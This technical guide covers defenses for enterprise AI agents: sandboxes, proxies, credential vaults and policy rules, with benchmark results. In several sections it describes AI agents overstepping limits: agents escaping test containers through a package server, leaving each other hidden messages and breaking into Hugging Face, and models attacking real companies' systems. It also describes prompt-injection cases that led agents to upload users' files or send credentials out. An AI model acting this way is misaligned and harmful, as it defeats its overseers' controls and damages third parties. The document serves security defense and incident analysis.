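| What the assistant could do | Does it pass the gateway? | How to close the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Query the sales database through its MCP server | Yes | No gap |
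| Query the database directly from sandbox code | No | Have the database accept only the MCP server's account |
| Call a tool server on the host's own machine | No | Route it through the gateway or check it in the framework |
| Send data from sandbox code to an outside address | At most the script does, not the connection | Block the sandbox's outside connections |
| Leave a process running after the call returns | No | Destroy the sandbox after each task |
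| Hand the email to the mailing agent over A2A | Only if the company routes A2A traffic through it | Route it and inspect the message |
| Answer a tool server's request for model output | No | Turn the feature off |
| Send the record to the model provider | No | Filter the input in the host |

The last row isn't on Toyoda and colleagues' list, which starts from the model's output. For a rule about data, the model's input matters as much as its output.

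A list made from documentation will have gaps, so the company also has to test each path. It can adapt the researchers' procedure by first loading a rule that must block a harmless test action, then confirming that the action fails and that the log contains the denial. Next, it performs one harmless action on each path and compares the gateway's log with records the gateway doesn't produce, such as the database's query log and a kernel sensor's output. If an effect has no matching decision in the gateway's log, the gateway didn't check that path. If the gateway logged a denial but the effect appears anyway, the enforcement is broken.

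### When to combine places

An agent that runs code usually needs more than one enforcement point, because the checks that can read an email's content can't track a program after it starts. For agents on a company's own machines, Errico recommends a gateway or framework check, backed up by a kernel check. For a vendor's agent, he recommends the vendor's hook plus checks on the company's own resources. A gateway may be enough if the agent can't run code and all its tools are remote and accept connections only from the gateway.

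Combining interception points below the kernel gives a policy more information and can also add coverage. Toyoda and colleagues conclude that it adds no coverage, which is true of the five paths above but not in general. By their own analysis, a gateway with a locked-down network stops direct outside connections, which a framework check misses.

Every extra check adds delay. Errico estimates, without having measured either, that a fixed rule takes less than a millisecond and that software comparing an action's meaning with the user's request takes tens to hundreds of milliseconds. At 200 calls a minute, a 100-millisecond check adds 20 seconds of waiting, so a slow check should run in only one place. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a gateway with a similar division, which runs decisions outside the proxy only if they must wait for stored data or another service,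 and processes each piece of streamed text inside it.

Duplicate rules are a bigger problem over time. The renewals rule would refer to recipients at the gateway, network addresses in the kernel and columns in the database. When the company adds a field to its confidential list, somebody has to update all three versions, and a forgotten update leaves a gap. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) recommends defining policies separately from the points that enforce them, and Errico suggests one policy engine for all the enforcement points. But if the shared engine breaks and every point fails closed, all the agents stop.

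When checks can only allow or deny an action, conflicts between them are harmless because the first denial stops the action. Checks that can also modify an action are harder to combine. If the account manager approves an email in the framework and the gateway then removes a paragraph, the customer receives a version that nobody approved. Changes should come before approval, and any later change should cancel the approval.

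An agent may also respond to a denial by trying another route. Zheng and colleagues criticise sandboxes that return a bare error code, and ActPlane instead returns a message with the rule the agent broke and how to comply. Jin and colleagues' framework instructs the model not to attempt a denied action by other means. Such messages may prevent wasted attempts, but a model can ignore them, so the other routes must still be checked or blocked. Blocking a route usually takes less work than checking it, if the agent has no legitimate use for it.

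## Confining the agent's files, network and credentials

An agent can't use a route that its environment doesn't provide. If the renewals assistant's sandbox has no network connection, code inside it can't send a customer's record to an outside address, and nobody has to judge whether a given transfer is legitimate. This holds whether the attempt came from planted text, a careless request by the account manager or a step the model generated to finish the job.

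Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, an engineering account from May 2026, starts from the same reasoning. Anthropic confines each of its three Claude agent products differently. It treats the model's training and safety filters as a second layer, because they affect what an agent tends to do but not what it can do. The account is a vendor's description of its own products, but it covers failures as well as designs. Willison (2026), in a blog post with the same title, welcomed it because the makers of sandboxing products rarely document them well enough for outsiders to know how far to trust them.

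### From process sandboxes to virtual machines

Sandboxes differ mainly in how much the confined code shares with the machine underneath.

An ordinary program on a laptop has the permissions of the person who started it. An operating-system sandbox takes some of these away from one program and anything that program starts. The kernel might, for example, block it from writing outside a certain folder or opening a network connection. The sandbox starts almost instantly, and the program can keep using the software installed on the machine. But the program still sends its requests to the same kernel as everything else on the machine, so a flaw in that kernel could let it escape.

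A container gives a group of programs their own view of files, network and running processes, but it normally shares the machine's kernel. gVisor, an open-source sandbox from Google, adds a second kernel between the programs and the real one. This second kernel runs as an ordinary program, handles most requests itself and passes only a small set on to the real kernel, so an attacker normally has to break through both. Programs that make many requests to the kernel run more slowly under gVisor.

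A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel. A hypervisor, the software that divides the real hardware among virtual machines, isolates each one from everything else. Code that takes over a virtual machine's kernel must still defeat the hypervisor to escape. A hypervisor fits Anderson's definition of a reference monitor better than a full operating system does, because it is usually smaller and offers fewer operations to test. Virtual machines need more memory and take longer to start.

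The operator also has to decide which files and network destinations the sandbox can access. A file mount makes a folder from the underlying machine appear inside the sandbox, with permission to read it, write to it or both. An egress proxy forwards the sandbox's outgoing traffic only to approved destinations, but it works only if the sandbox has no other network route.

For the renewals assistant, the host can fetch the customer's record and mount it read-only in the sandbox, next to an empty folder for the draft email. The host also contacts the mailing agent, so the sandbox needs no network connection.

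### Three products, three designs

Claude.ai, a chat service, can run code on Anthropic's servers in a gVisor container that lasts for one session. The code can't access the user's computer, so the main concerns are protecting Anthropic's systems and isolating customers from each other, as in ordinary cloud security. Anthropic focused its review on the parts it had built around gVisor, because capable attackers had been testing gVisor itself for years. The agent can do less under this design because it has no lasting workspace and can't access the user's files.

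Claude Code, a programming agent, would be of little use under those limits because it runs on a developer's own machine and needs the files, the command line and the network. Anthropic first let it read freely but made it ask before every write, command or network connection. Developers can read shell commands, so they could have judged each request, but users approved about 93% of them and paid less attention as the number of requests grew.

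Anthropic then added an operating-system sandbox, using Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. Inside it, the agent can read files and write within the project folder, but has no network access by default. Users no longer had to approve writes to the project folder, because the sandbox limited the damage a write could do. Permission prompts fell by 84%. That figure doesn't measure how much harm the sandbox prevented or whether users read the remaining prompts more carefully.

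The third product, Claude Cowork, does general office work on a desktop computer. Its users often can't tell whether a shell command is safe, so asking them to approve commands would be no protection. Anthropic therefore chose a full virtual machine as the boundary, containing only the folder the user selects and a settings folder. The user's login credentials stay outside the virtual machine, in the computer's own password store.

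At first, Cowork's whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, including the loop that calls the model. This was more secure than Claude Code's design, in which a process outside the sandbox decides whether to sandbox each command. Persuasive planted text or a tired user's click can get that process to run a command unconfined. Cowork had no such process, so nothing could grant an exception. But when the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork stopped working and couldn't help the user find the fault. Anthropic moved the loop out of the virtual machine and left code execution inside. It considers the loss of security minimal because the virtual machine still limits which files and network the code can reach.

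Anthropic also moved the MCP servers that run on the user's own computer out of the virtual machine. Some of them had to reach local databases and other programs, and updates to the virtual machine kept breaking them. Anthropic now treats these servers like any other software a user might install and lets administrators decide which ones to allow. That division of work is reasonable, but it means a company can't rely on the virtual machine to confine everything the agent does, and local MCP servers belong on the list of unchecked routes.

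Cowork can mount files as read-only, read and write, or read and write without deletion. The last option would help against accidents like the one PocketOS had, though an agent that can write to a file can presumably still overwrite its contents. Anthropic also warns that a shortcut inside an approved folder can point to a file outside it, so the software has to work out where the shortcut leads before it checks the path.

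### Settings that ran before consent

Claude Code asks users whether they trust a project folder before it starts work there. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of flaws that took effect before the user had answered. In the most direct case, a developer downloaded a project to review someone else's changes, and the project's settings file contained a command. Claude Code read the settings during start-up and ran the command before asking whether the developer trusted the folder.

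Saltzer and Schroeder's requirement that complete mediation cover start-up applies here. Anthropic fixed all three flaws by not reading or running any of a folder's settings until the user accepts the folder. It advises other developers to treat opening a project like a request from the internet, even though the files are already on the machine.

Consent can also fail when someone tricks the user into giving the agent a harmful instruction. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic persuaded an employee by email to paste a prompt into Claude Code. Among ordinary set-up steps, the prompt included an instruction to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 trials. A filter that looks for departures from the user's wishes could not detect this, because the user had supplied the instruction. Errico's comparison of each action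 with the user's request would presumably have allowed it too.

Anthropic concludes that only the environment could have stopped this, by blocking the transfer or by keeping the credentials file out of reach. By default, the sandbox blocks the transfer but lets the agent read files outside the project, including the credentials file. A company that opens the network for such an agent should at the same time restrict which files the agent can read.

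### Data that left through an approved domain

Cowork needs Anthropic's API to work, so its egress proxy allowed traffic to the API's address. An outside party reported to Anthropic that an attacker could use this permission to steal files. The attack began with a file in the user's folder that contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them to that account. The proxy let the files through because the destination was on its approved list.

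Anthropic had thought of the list as a filter on destinations, but it now calls each entry a "capability grant" because allowing an address allows every function that anyone can reach there. In this case, permission to call the model also let the agent store files in a stranger's account. Checking the key wouldn't have helped, because the key was valid. Unlike Hardy's compiler, which misused its own authority, this agent used authority the attacker had given it.

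The repair adds a second proxy, inside the virtual machine, that intercepts and inspects traffic to Anthropic's API. It passes only requests that carry the token issued to that virtual machine for that session, so a request with the attacker's key fails. It also blocks request options that would make Anthropic's servers fetch material from elsewhere. Anthropic put the proxy inside the virtual machine because its servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's.

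A proxy inside the virtual machine is easier to tamper with than one outside it. Anthropic lists six main isolation mechanisms for Cowork, and only two sit outside the virtual machine's kernel, where they would keep working if an agent took full control of the kernel. The repair also protects only one destination. It was relatively easy for Anthropic because it operates the API, issues the tokens and builds the virtual machine. A company whose agent calls someone else's service has to find out whether it can inspect the traffic and whether the requests identify the account.

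The same analysis is worth doing for every address on an agent's list. The renewals assistant and the tools around it might need these:

| Approved destination | Why the agent needs it | What else the approval permits | A narrower control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider's API | To send input and receive output | Uploads to another customer's account | Pass only requests with the company's own token |
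| Package server | To install software | Storing files there; reaching the internet through it, if it has a flaw | A read-only copy of approved packages, on a server without internet access |
| Code-hosting site | To download a library | Publishing data in a public project | Allow downloads from named projects only |
| Mailing agent | To send renewal emails | Sending any text to any recipient | Check recipient and text before the hand-over |

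The list also goes out of date, because the operator of a remote tool can change what the tool does at any time after approval. If a tool runs on the company's own machines, the company can inspect it and keep it at a fixed version. Anthropic recommends that customers first use made-up data to test remote tools that are not in its reviewed directory.

The hypervisors, gVisor and kernel request filter that Anthropic used held up in all of these cases. Anthropic had built the failed proxy itself, and it advises others to be wary of custom components.

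### Isolation from the customer's own security software

Many companies install endpoint detection and response software, which monitors the programs on each employee's computer for signs of an attack. When corporate security teams evaluated Cowork, they found that this software detected it only as a single process and couldn't monitor what ran inside its virtual machine.

Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards but acknowledges that this isn't live monitoring. A kernel check of the kind described earlier misses the agent's file operations if it runs on the laptop, because those operations go to the virtual machine's kernel. A company can put a sensor inside the virtual machine if the vendor permits it, or check the tool calls at a gateway. Otherwise it has to decide, preferably before buying the product, whether stronger isolation is worth the loss of visibility.

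### Credentials in a vault

Credentials stored in a sandbox are poorly protected, because any code that runs there may be able to read them. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes this mistake in an early design of its hosted agent service, which kept the agent loop, the session's log, the credentials and the code that Claude wrote in one container. An attacker only needed a prompt injection that got Claude to read its own environment, and could then use the credentials found there to start new sessions without the original restrictions.

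The usual remedy is to issue credentials with narrow permissions. Anthropic considered this insufficient alone because it relies on a guess about what a model can't do with a limited credential, and models keep getting better. So it moved the agent loop out of the container and put the credentials for outside tools in a vault. When Claude calls one of these tools, the request goes to a proxy with a token that identifies the session. The proxy fetches the matching credential from the vault and calls the tool itself, so neither the sandbox nor the agent loop receives the credential.

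For code repositories, Anthropic instead uses each repository's token to copy the code into the sandbox at the start and to set up the connection for later updates, so the agent doesn't handle the token itself. Anthropic's description doesn't explain how the token stays hidden from code that can inspect the connection's settings, which matters to anyone buying or building this arrangement.

A vault prevents anyone from stealing the credential and using it elsewhere, but it doesn't prevent misuse through the proxy. If planted text causes the renewals assistant to look up other customers, the proxy will make those calls with the real database credential. The credential therefore still needs narrow permissions.

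### OpenAI's package server

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment that the company operated itself and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI described the incident in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and in a longer technical report.

According to OpenAI's technical report, agents in training and testing ran in containers, some of which were meant to have no internet access. The agents could install software through an internal package server, JFrog's Artifactory, which could reach the internet to fetch packages. OpenAI had given many of the agents the same credential for the server, and in May agents in training began using it to leave each other messages there, which didn't require exploiting a flaw. By 26 May, some had also exploited a flaw in the server to make it contact the internet for them.

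After heavy agent activity brought the server down in early July, OpenAI took it offline, withdrew the shared credential from new work and blocked the weak points it knew of. It resumed the tests on 7 July. The next day agents found another way to the internet through the same server. On 9 July, OpenAI's network controls blocked one agent's direct attempt to connect, and the agent went through the package server instead. The break-in at Hugging Face followed between 11 and 13 July.

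The network block stopped the containers from connecting directly to the internet, but it depended on the package server, which had internet access and would use it on an agent's behalf. Cowork's proxy had a similar gap, although the attacker there used a normal function of the approved service, while OpenAI's agents also found previously unknown flaws. The case also qualifies Anthropic's advice about custom components. Artifactory is an established commercial product, but package servers are mainly meant to deliver software, and using one as part of a security boundary places different demands on it.

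Difficult tasks increased that pressure, because an agent that can't finish its task by the permitted route has more reason to try others. The agents were taking a hacking test with 898 tasks, 198 of which OpenAI's models had never solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the agents' message board.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI also missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. One internal team noticed forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June an alarm led staff to a test run that was using the package server to reach other systems, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI already monitored its models' written reasoning in many training runs, but not in these tests. It says the monitoring it was using by late August,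 which it had improved with hindsight, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

After connecting the two events, OpenAI removed the package server from the environment, put every workload in a small virtual machine and at first denied all outside connections. In the longer term, it aims to ensure that taking over a single workload or supporting service is not enough to reach the internet. It now also requires monitoring of its more capable models' written reasoning in all training and tests where they use tools.

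### One open connection at Irregular

Irregular is a company that builds and hosts security tests for AI developers. In 2026, agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google reached real companies' systems or the public internet from Irregular's test environment. A configuration error had left internet access open, so the agents didn't have to break out of the environment.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) is the most detailed of the early accounts. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems. The instructions told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, which was false because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. In one incident, a model published a malicious software package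 that ran on 15 real systems during the hour it was available.

A later assessment by Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January 2026, which the first search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others of similar severity. In July, Anthropic had said that the models mistook the real systems for part of the exercise. It now thinks their reasoning was biased towards that conclusion despite considerable evidence against it. The company believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been cut off from the internet as intended.

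The incidents also went unnoticed for a long time. In a letter, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, criticised Anthropic because the earliest incident then under discussion, from April, had gone undetected for roughly three months. The office found nothing to suggest that Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught it. Anthropic did not find the January incident until August.

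Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. In a security drive that began in April, it had set its own computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default, but the drive missed some tests, especially those run by other companies. Anthropic has since moved its riskiest internal tests into stronger isolation and added a classifier that stops a tool call when a model tries to escape or unexpectedly gets internet access.

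Outside testers of its less restricted models now have to commit to a set of practices:

- The sandbox has no internet access by default. Its only outside connection is to the model's API, and the API keys stay outside it.
- The tester verifies this configuration before every evaluation.
- The model itself first tries to escape, under close supervision and without internet access.
- The tester confirms that each task has a solution.
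- The prompt states limits as instructions ("you should not access the internet") and not as facts about the environment, which may turn out to be wrong.

Less is public about the other three companies. According to Tech Trenches' *How Four AI Labs Breached Nine Real Companies*, OpenAI disclosed its Irregular case on 4 August and said it was separate from the Hugging Face break-in and involved no escape. Meta disclosed its case a day later and blamed Irregular's configuration. StartupCafe's *Un startup din Israel, în centrul incidentelor de securitate cibernetică* adds that Meta had learned of the problem from Irregular and was investigating.

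Google confirmed in September that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May, using a guessed password in one case and credentials from public repositories in the others. In TelecomTalk's *Google Gemini Hacked Three Companies During a Cybersecurity Test*, Google security executive Heather Adkins is quoted as saying that the company had informed the three organisations and worked with its partner on changes to the testing process. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Google hadn't announced the incidents earlier because it believed its safety checks had worked, since the model had stopped by itself each time.

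Irregular told ETV Bharat and other outlets that it had fixed all known problems. According to The Blaze's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026), Irregular's 14 August analysis doesn't give the total number of real systems that models attacked. Outsiders therefore can't tell how far the damage went.

These tests were unusual because the models had instructions to break into computers and the companies had switched off some of the safeguards that protect ordinary customers. A missing firewall rule is unlikely to lead the renewals assistant to attack strangers' computers. But the configuration error was a common one, and four well-resourced companies relied on a boundary that another firm operated. Trying to open an outside connection from inside the sandbox before each run would probably have revealed the error. A company that uses a hosted sandbox can run the same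 check in a few minutes and should repeat it after every change.

### Harm through permitted access

Confinement can't stop an agent from misusing access that the operator deliberately granted. In another incident, which the UK AI Security Institute reported in August, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test. The testers had given it internet access on purpose, as Anthropic notes, so there was no boundary for it to cross. They needed a way to distinguish permitted from forbidden uses of an open connection.

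Ordinary products have the same problem on a smaller scale. Cowork's virtual machine gives an agent access to the folder the user selected and keeps it away from the rest of the computer, but Anthropic acknowledges that an agent under an attacker's influence could still damage the contents of that folder.

Even if the renewals assistant runs in a sandbox with no network access, has a read-only copy of one customer's record, and has every credential kept in a vault, its job still requires it to pass an email to the mailing agent. If the draft mentions the customer's confidential discount, these restrictions won't stop the mailing agent from sending it. To stop that email, the company needs a rule on the call to the mailing agent that takes account of the recipient and the text.

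## Writing rules that decide on a single action

A rule on the call to the mailing agent can use only the information the policy engine receives. Before the host carries out a tool call, it sends the engine four things: who is acting and for whom, which operation the agent wants to run, the arguments, and any context the decision needs, such as the time or the customer's record.

### How Cedar reaches a decision

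AWS developed Cedar, an open-source language for such rules. A Cedar rule permits or forbids an actor to perform an operation on a resource, and it can add conditions on the arguments. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives two example rules for a customer service agent. One permits refunds below $500, and the other forbids refunds on orders more than 90 days old.

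According to AWS, the engine allows a request only if at least one matching rule permits it and none forbids it. A $200 refund on a month-old order matches only the permission, so the engine allows it. The same refund on a four-month-old order matches both rules, so the engine denies it. A request to apply a discount matches neither rule, so the engine denies that too.

Denying by default is a principle from Saltzer and Schroeder. Letting a prohibition override a permission is useful when several teams write rules for the same agent. If the security team forbids something, no permission that the sales team adds later can allow it. The order of the rules doesn't matter, so reordering them can't change a decision. AWS's *Common policy patterns* includes an emergency rule that forbids every call through a gateway, and it works even if the existing permissions stay in place.

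The drawback is that any exception has to be written into the prohibition itself. In another of AWS's examples, one rule permits refunds under $100 for gold customers and another forbids refunds under $500 for gold and platinum customers. Gold customers therefore get no refunds, which is probably not what either rule's author wanted.

Cedar has no loops and keeps no state between decisions. This makes rules quick to evaluate and lets software prove properties of them, but the host has to supply any history that a rule needs.

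A policy in Rego, the language of Open Policy Agent, can compute almost any structured result from the request and other data, including decisions such as "ask for approval". Rego also leaves more to the author, who has to write the default denial and decide what happens when rules conflict. If the author forgets the default and no rule matches, the engine returns no result, which the host must treat as a denial.

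### A rule for the renewal email

In plain pseudocode, the renewals rule needs a permission and a prohibition:

```
PERMIT  the renewals assistant to call send_email
WHEN    the account manager is responsible for this customer
AND     the recipient is the customer's address in the sales database

FORBID  any agent to call send_email
WHEN    the text contains a value from a confidential field
        of this customer's record
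```

The assistant supplies the recipient and the text as arguments, and the host has to supply everything else. The host takes the account manager's identity from their login and the customer from their original request, then looks up the address and the confidential values in the database. If the model could choose which customer the rule refers to, it could also choose which values the engine looks for.

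Suppose the customer has a confidential discount of 18%. Three calls would go as follows:

| Call | Permission matches | Prohibition matches | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the customer's address: "Your contract ends on 31 March." | Yes | No | Allow |
| To the customer's address: "You will keep your 18% discount." | Yes | Yes | Deny |
| To another address: "Your contract ends on 31 March." | No | No | Deny |

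The prohibition misses a discount written as "eighteen per cent", and if the database stores the discount as the bare number 18, it also blocks an email that mentions 18 March. Better matching would reduce both errors, but no list of patterns covers every paraphrase.

### Policy in Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore

Cedar rules have been generally available in Bedrock AgentCore, AWS's service for running agents, since March, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). Administrators store the rules in a policy engine and attach it to a gateway between the agents and their MCP tools. The gateway checks every tool call that passes through it. It also removes from the agent's tool list any tool that the rules would always deny, so the model normally has no reason to try it.

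Administrators can write rules in Cedar themselves or describe them in ordinary language for a model to translate. Software then checks that the tools and parameters in the translated rule exist, and uses mathematical analysis to look for rules that permit everything or nothing. When administrators attach the rules to a gateway, the software analyzes the whole set, and the attachment fails if there is a conflict such as the one over gold customers.

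The analysis can't determine whether a rule matches its author's intention. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* sets a refund limit of "$500 or less" and then gives a rule that tests for less than $500. The rule is valid Cedar and contradicts nothing, but it blocks a refund of exactly $500.

AgentCore's rules can use the call's arguments and facts from the user's login token, such as a role. The token is the safer source because the model can't alter it. AWS lists no other available context, although one of its published examples also uses the current time. AgentCore can't express the renewals rule as written because neither source contains the customer's address on file or the confidential values. The company could replace the general email tool with one that takes a customer number and looks up the address itself, but it would still need to check the email's text for confidential values.

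AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026) describes a June addition that may help with the text. Rules can now use results from Guardrails, Amazon's content classifiers. In Classmethod's *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies*, a developer explains that the classifiers return scores between 0 and 1, which the rule compares with a threshold. The score is still a classifier's estimate, even though the comparison is exact.

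The policy engine can run in LOG_ONLY mode, which records decisions without applying them. This is useful for testing new rules on real traffic, but it is only monitoring, so an auditor should check the mode as well as the rules.

AWS announced another product, Greenlight, in December. IT Pro's *Big tech is still talking about the ‘foundations’ of AI adoption* (2026) reports that Greenlight lets companies define clear rules for agents. It is still in preview, according to HeadTopics' *AWS, AI 에이전트 통제 기술 '트러스트 인 디스' 공개* (2026), so companies can't yet judge it by its record in production.

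### Rules written by hand

The company that runs an agent knows its own policies best, so it is the obvious choice to write many of the rules. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduced an early language for writing them. Each rule combines an event, a condition and a response. For example, a rule can check before a bank transfer whether the recipient is a family member, and require the user's confirmation if not. Other responses stop the agent, run a fixed action or have the model re-evaluate the action. An action that matches no rule goes ahead, whereas Cedar would deny it by default.

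The researchers gave a programming agent 750 risky requests in 25 categories. It refused some, and in 422 cases it tried to run a program. Their hand-written rules flagged 333 of these programs. In two categories, which together had 58 programs, the rules flagged nothing because the agent hadn't produced the flaw the request asked for. Without those two categories, the rules flagged 91%. The researchers then reviewed the flagged programs and let 58 through as harmless. They had written the rules from the benchmark's own descriptions of the risks, so a company should expect its rules to flag a lower share of programs when nobody has described the risks to it.

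Evaluating the conditions took about 3 milliseconds in these tests. That is more than Errico's estimate of under 1 millisecond, but negligible compared with the average run of 25 seconds.

Wang and colleagues also had OpenAI's o1 model write the rules from a few examples. Its rules caught 87% of the risky code but tended to cover only the sensitive files that appeared in the examples. For a household robot, the model turned a vague instruction about unsafe pouring into a ban on pouring anything, even water on a houseplant. A person reviewing the rules before use could easily have caught that mistake, but the missing files would have been harder to notice.

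### Rules generated for each task

A fixed set of rules has to allow everything the agent might need in any task. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, instead have a model write a new set for each request:

1. Before the agent reads any outside data, the model reads the user's request and the tool descriptions. It writes rules that permit only the calls the task seems to need.
2. The engine checks each tool call, applying prohibitions first and blocking any call that no rule permits.
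3. When a tool returns new information, the model can propose updated rules.
4. A solver, which is software that can prove statements in logic, compares the two sets. Updates that only narrow the permissions take effect at once, and anything broader needs approval.

If A(P) is the set of calls that rules P allow, an update from P to P′ takes effect automatically only when A(P′) ⊆ A(P), meaning that P′ allows no new calls. Planted text may persuade the model to propose a dangerous permission, but that permission can't take effect without approval.

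For the renewals assistant, the model might permit a lookup of one customer and an email to that customer's address. If the assistant followed an instruction in the notes field to look up another customer, it would need a broader permission, which an approver could refuse. In the researchers' example, a generated rule fixes the recipient of a Slack message but permits any text. A similar rule for the renewal email would allow the assistant to disclose the confidential discount, so the company would have to add its prohibition on disclosure by hand. Progent applies such fixed rules first, and generated rules can't override their prohibitions.

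Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do banking, travel and office tasks while some tool results contain planted instructions. Progent cut the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%. The researchers approved every broader permission automatically to simulate a careless user, so this result depends on how well the model wrote the rules. When a careful person reviewed the initial rules and each expansion, no attacks succeeded. Only 6% of updates needed approval, few enough that someone might read them properly.

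*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete rules, and that writing them by hand is error-prone. The solver doesn't remove this weakness, because it can prove only that new rules are no broader than the old ones, which may be wrong themselves.

### Rules learned before deployment

*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) moves the model's rule-writing to before deployment. A model drafts rules from tool descriptions, harmless tasks and past failures. A solver looks for cases in which the draft would violate a fixed security requirement, and the model revises the draft until none remain. Administrators then review the rules and freeze them.

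At runtime, a model fills in a fixed form about each call, recording for instance whether an argument came from the user or from an untrusted email. The frozen rules then use the form to decide. The decision is predictable once the form is complete, but it can still be wrong if the model fills in the form incorrectly, and the solver's proof doesn't cover such errors.

The researchers tested ActGov on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, a newer benchmark in which agents also have to follow legitimate instructions from third parties. They reran Progent on both. The table gives their results with DeepSeek V4 Pro, along with the earlier teams' own figures. The task success figures are for runs without an attack.

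| System and test | Successful attacks or hazards, before → after | Task success, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec, household robot | 0–79%, by type of hazard → 0% | 58.6% → 54.3% |
| Progent, AgentDojo, own test | 39.9% → 1.0% | About the same, by the team's account |
| Progent, AgentDojo, rerun | 6.1% → 0.8% | 87.8% → 81.6% |
| ActGov, AgentDojo | 6.1% → 0.0% | 87.8% → 75.5% |
| Progent, AgentDyn, rerun | 8.6% → 1.4% | 76.7% → 21.7% |
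| ActGov, AgentDyn | 8.6% → 0.7% | 76.7% → 60.0% |

The AgentSpec figures concern dangerous instructions from the user, not planted text, so they aren't comparable with the rest.

Progent completes more tasks than ActGov on AgentDojo with this model, but far fewer on AgentDyn. Progent's rules are often too narrow there, presumably because the right action depends on what the agent finds along the way. ActGov had an advantage in the comparison because its rules were developed on half of each benchmark, with human review, and tested on the other half. When the rules developed on AgentDojo were applied to AgentDyn, no attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 10% of its tasks. A company that adds new tools will probably have to redo much of the work of developing rules.

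On AgentDyn with DeepSeek V4 Pro, ActGov prevents about 8 successful attacks per 100 attacked runs but loses about 17 completed tasks per 100 ordinary runs. With the three other models tested, it loses at most about 3. Even the larger loss might be worth accepting for the renewals assistant, because an account manager can write a blocked email by hand but can't recall a leaked record. It probably isn't worth accepting for an agent that only books meeting rooms.

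### Checks that raise task success

Checks can also help an agent finish its work. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) studied this on the airline tasks in τ²-bench, a benchmark for customer service agents. The agent is told to follow the airline's written policy, but the tools carry out any well-formed call. If the agent cancels a ticket that the policy doesn't allow anyone to cancel, the tool reports success. With GPT-4o mini, a cheap model, 78% of failed runs left the database wrong and produced no error message.

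The researchers added four small checks that ran before any change to the database. They tested whether a booking qualified for cancellation, whether a baggage change followed the rules, whether the agent was changing the number of passengers, and whether it had read a record before writing to it. Each check read the current database and either allowed the call or rejected it with a reason. After a rejection, the agent could try something else.

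| Test | Success without checks | Success with checks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, 50 tasks, 5 runs each | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| The same tasks, 15 new runs each | 30.8% | 43.1% |
| First test, 26 tasks where a check rejected a call | 13.8% | 33.1% |
| First test, the other 24 tasks | 46.7% | 51.7% |
| GPT-5.2, 50 tasks, 5 runs each | 61.2% | 71.6% |

Most of the gain came from tasks in which a check rejected something, as expected if the checks caused the gain. The smaller change in the other tasks could be due to chance. The GPT-5.2 result is weaker evidence because nobody has repeated it and its confidence interval begins just above zero.

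The benchmark helps explain why the checks raised success here and lowered it for ActGov. A run in τ²-bench fails if the database ends up wrong, so blocking a forbidden change gives the agent another chance to pass. In one task, though, the agent kept getting the same rejection and never succeeded.

The checks varied greatly in quality. All 161 of the cancellation check's rejections in the audited runs were correct, but only 2 of the baggage check's 42 were. The checks also failed open, which may be acceptable in an experiment but not for a rule that protects customer data.

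Reddy and colleagues wrote and tested the checks on the same set of tasks, and they didn't try simply repeating the rules in the prompt. The reasons given with each rejection may have helped as much as the blocking. The experiment does show that a few lines of code can prevent an error that a model keeps making, if the database contains enough information to detect it.

A tool's developer can also build and maintain such checks inside the tool, where they apply to every agent that calls it. The retail tools in the same benchmark already work this way, and extra checks there brought no improvement. But the developer usually doesn't know what the account manager asked for or which fields the company considers confidential. A sensible division is for developers to enforce what must hold for every caller, for the company to write its own prohibitions, and for generated rules to narrow the permissions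 for each task.

### Where rules on single actions fail

Saltzer and Schroeder warned that a missing prohibition can go unnoticed. If the company leaves its profit margin off the list of confidential fields, the engine will allow an email that mentions the margin and log it as a permitted call. Running the rules in LOG_ONLY mode won't reveal the omission unless somebody reads the allowed calls.

A call's arguments may come from an attacker, because planted text can influence anything the model writes. A rule can use the arguments to identify what the agent wants to do, but the facts that entitle the agent to do it have to come from another source. AWS's rule against refunds after 90 days calculates the order's age from a date in the arguments, so a false date defeats it. The check should read the date from the company's own records. In one of Reddy and colleagues' tasks, a customer gives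 false information to get a forbidden cancellation. The agent handled it correctly in all 16 runs with checks that read the database, compared with at most one in 16 without them.

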